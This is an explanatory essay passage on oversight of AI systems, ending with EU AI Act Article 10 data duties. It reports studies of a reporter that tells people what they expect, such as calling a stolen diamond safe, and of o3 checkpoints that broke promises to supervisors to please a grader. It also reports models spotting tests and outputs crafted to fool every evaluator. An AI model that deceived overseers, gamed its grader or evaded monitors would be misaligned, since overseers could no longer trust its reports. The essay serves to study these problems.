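If people label 1,000 training situations and get 20 wrong, the direct translator will disagree with 20 labels and the human simulator with none, so training will favour the simulator. If people get all 1,000 right, both reporters will score 100 percent, and the labels can't be used to choose between them. Their answers will differ only when something happens that would fool a person, such as a hidden theft, which the translator will report while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

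Testing on more situations that people have labelled won't reveal which reporter the developers have built. The developers could stage thefts that look convincing on camera and check the reporter's answers, since they would know the truth in those cases. But a reporter that passes could still fail on a trick the developers couldn't think of or stage.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. For simplicity, they assume that both the model and the people reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables connected by probabilities, and they acknowledge that real models are messier. Extra cameras and more careful labellers might be enough in practice, though Christiano and colleagues object that a system capable of more sophisticated plans might defeat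 these measures too. They do establish that perfect labels on easy cases don't guarantee truthful answers on hard ones.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looks for a related tendency in real models. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or an automated test. Like the two reporters, a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

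To separate them, the researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who preferred honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

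| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided with the grader more on average in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described programming style preferences, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders, the results changed much less during training. The researchers also compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

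Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been a poor test. Some models identified such prompts as tests and chose the user's preference because they predicted that a grader would reward that choice.

These results come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, since both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than before they read any documents. The experiment concerns beliefs about a grader's preferences, while a human simulator reproduces a person's beliefs about the world. But the two are connected, because a model that seeks its grader's approval and expects the grader to accept a plausible mistake as correct has a reason to give the mistaken answer.

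In this experiment, the researchers knew which behaviour went with which preference because they had written the documents themselves. A developer can get the same kind of knowledge about any model it can train further, so this check doesn't depend on an answer key that will be missing in real use.

### Oversight experiments and where their answers came from

Scalable oversight methods help people, or weaker but more trusted models, check the work of more capable AI systems. Testing such a method requires questions that the overseer finds hard but whose answers the experimenter can grade.

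In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. In one experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence in those rose less.

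Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Their final accuracy averaged 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for the rest. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without research.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if reading GPT-4's answers replaced people's own mistakes with GPT-4's. That would matter even with the same average, because a majority vote can correct mistakes that people make separately but not mistakes they all took from the same source.

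In the other experiment, 192 people discussed questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. Some first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, and there was no significant benefit overall. The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Those participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

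Experts wrote or adapted the questions for these experiments and verified the answers. A hospital or law firm could build a similar test, but only from questions its own experts can answer. It would most need the oversight on questions they can't answer.

Hearing an objection may help a judge more than doing research alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared two ways for a weaker model to judge whether a stronger model's solution was correct. In one, the judge heard only the stronger model's argument for its solution. In the other, it also heard the same stronger model, acting as a critic, agree or object. The paper measured performance by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions with one for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge gains little by always giving the same verdict.

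The critic improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added nothing measurable. In the pairs where the researchers tested it, having two independent advocates for a solution didn't match the benefit of having one critic.

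In every successful pair, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. When there was a critic, the judge mostly summarised what it had said. Because they studied only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis.

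Their answers came from test programs for 976 coding problems and hidden solutions to 120 visual puzzles. Nothing like this exists for a research proposal or the design of an experiment, and they say they haven't shown that debate would help there. They recommend checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge, but that check also requires correct answers, so it is hardest to do where debate would be most useful. Developers can find out without an answer key whether a judge checks claims for itself, by reading the transcripts.

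A different approach makes use of experts who can't answer a question but can rule something out. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments. For each multiple-choice question with K options, the researchers select one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is right. They set aside the questions where the specialist says yes, which provide ordinary labels. Among the rest, let q be the share in which the AI system's answer differs from the option that the specialist ruled out. The estimated accuracy is then

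A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, if each question has four options and the system avoids the ruled-out option 90 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. A system with 70 percent accuracy is wrong 30 percent of the time. Because the ruled-out option is picked at random from the three wrong ones, it should match a third of those wrong answers, or 10 percent of all cases.

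Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the answer. In this example, an estimate from about 386 judgments that rule out an option is as precise as one from 100 full answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 percent, matching the precision of 100 full answers takes 7,100 such judgments.

The option must be chosen at random. If specialists could choose it, they might rule out absurd options that no AI system would pick. Then q and the estimated accuracy would both be 100 percent, however bad the system was. This is the selective labels problem again, with specialists selecting the options instead of the cases.

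Yin and colleagues tested the method without real specialists. They generated the experts' judgments from the answer keys of existing benchmarks, so the simulated experts never made a mistake. The method has an advantage over an answer key because real specialists could supply such judgments even for questions that nobody can fully answer, but they would sometimes be wrong. If, in the example above, specialists rejected the right answer one time in ten when asked about it, regardless of the AI system's answer, the estimate would fall from 70 to about 64 percent. The list of options also has to include the right answer, which isn't guaranteed when nobody knows what it is.

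### Reviewing only the outputs that a filter flags

Once an AI system is in use, people can read only a small part of what it writes. A common-sense solution is to have people review only the outputs that an automatic filter flags as suspicious. Suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs and the filter flags 200, of which reviewers find 100 harmful. Another 98 harmful outputs are among the 9,800 that the filter didn't flag.

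The reviewers can tell that half the flags are false alarms, but not that the filter missed almost half of the harmful outputs, because every harmful output in their records is one the filter caught. Judged by those records alone, the filter catches 100 percent of harmful outputs. These are selective labels, with the filter's flag as the decision D.

A random sample of the unflagged outputs would reveal the problem, as random audits do for tax returns. The table shows what reviewers would learn from samples in which 1 percent of the outputs are harmful, matching the true rate. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

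| Unflagged outputs reviewed | Harmful ones found | Estimated number missed | Share of harmful outputs that the filter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 500 | 5 | 30 to 230 | 30% to 77% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 60 to 150 | 40% to 63% |

Finding no harmful outputs in a sample doesn't rule out harmful outputs in the rest. If reviewers read 300 unflagged outputs and find none harmful, the true rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean 98 missed outputs among 9,800 unflagged ones.

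*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains why reviewing the cases on which several AI evaluators disagree can't replace reviewing a random sample. Some developers might prefer to review those cases because they seem the most likely to contain mistakes. Disagreement does help to find ambiguous requests and errors peculiar to one evaluator, but it can't reveal an error that every evaluator makes. An AI system trained to score well with those evaluators could come to produce exactly the outputs that they all misjudge.

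The choice of what to review also affects later versions of the filter, through the same feedback loop as in policing. If a developer treats unflagged outputs as harmless when training the next filter, the 98 missed ones become examples of acceptable output.

Random sampling solves the selection problem but not the problem of shared error. Reviewers without medical training will pass a harmful answer in a random sample too if they don't notice its subtle medical mistake. A developer could send part of the sample to specialists, or check the claims against something other than a reader's opinion, and compare the results with the ordinary reviews. That would show how often the reviewers are wrong, at least for mistakes the better check can detect.

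### What EU law asks about training data

The EU's AI Act contains duties that address several of these problems. They apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), include systems for assessing credit and for law enforcement. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers of such systems to have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data. Among other things, these practices must cover:

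- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them
- how people labelled and cleaned the data
- the assumptions developers make about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent"
- possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs
- gaps in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and how to deal with them

The duty to state what the data should measure comes close to requiring developers to name both the label and the target. A developer who uses arrests to predict offending would have to state the assumption that arrests reflect offending. The wording about outputs and future inputs covers feedback loops.

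Article 10 also requires datasets to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. According to one of the Act's introductory recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these requirements also cover the labels. The datasets must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. For a lender, those people are all applicants, so a dataset of only approved customers looks hard to defend without some correction for the missing outcomes.

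It is less clear how much this will change in practice. Article 10 does not specify a method, such as random sampling or bounds. A lender could examine its data, conclude that rejected applicants probably resemble approved ones, and record this as an assumption. A regulator would then have to judge whether the assumption is reasonable while lacking the same outcomes. The requirement to avoid errors "to the best extent possible" also does little about a shared error nobody has noticed. Because the article covers high-risk systems, it doesn't automatically apply to the human ratings behind a general-purpose chatbot.

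None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore keep using an unchanged model from 2026 for several years before the duties apply to it, and a private bank could keep using one indefinitely. The amendment refers to changes in a system's "designs", so banks and regulators may disagree about whether retraining a credit model on new loans counts as a design change.
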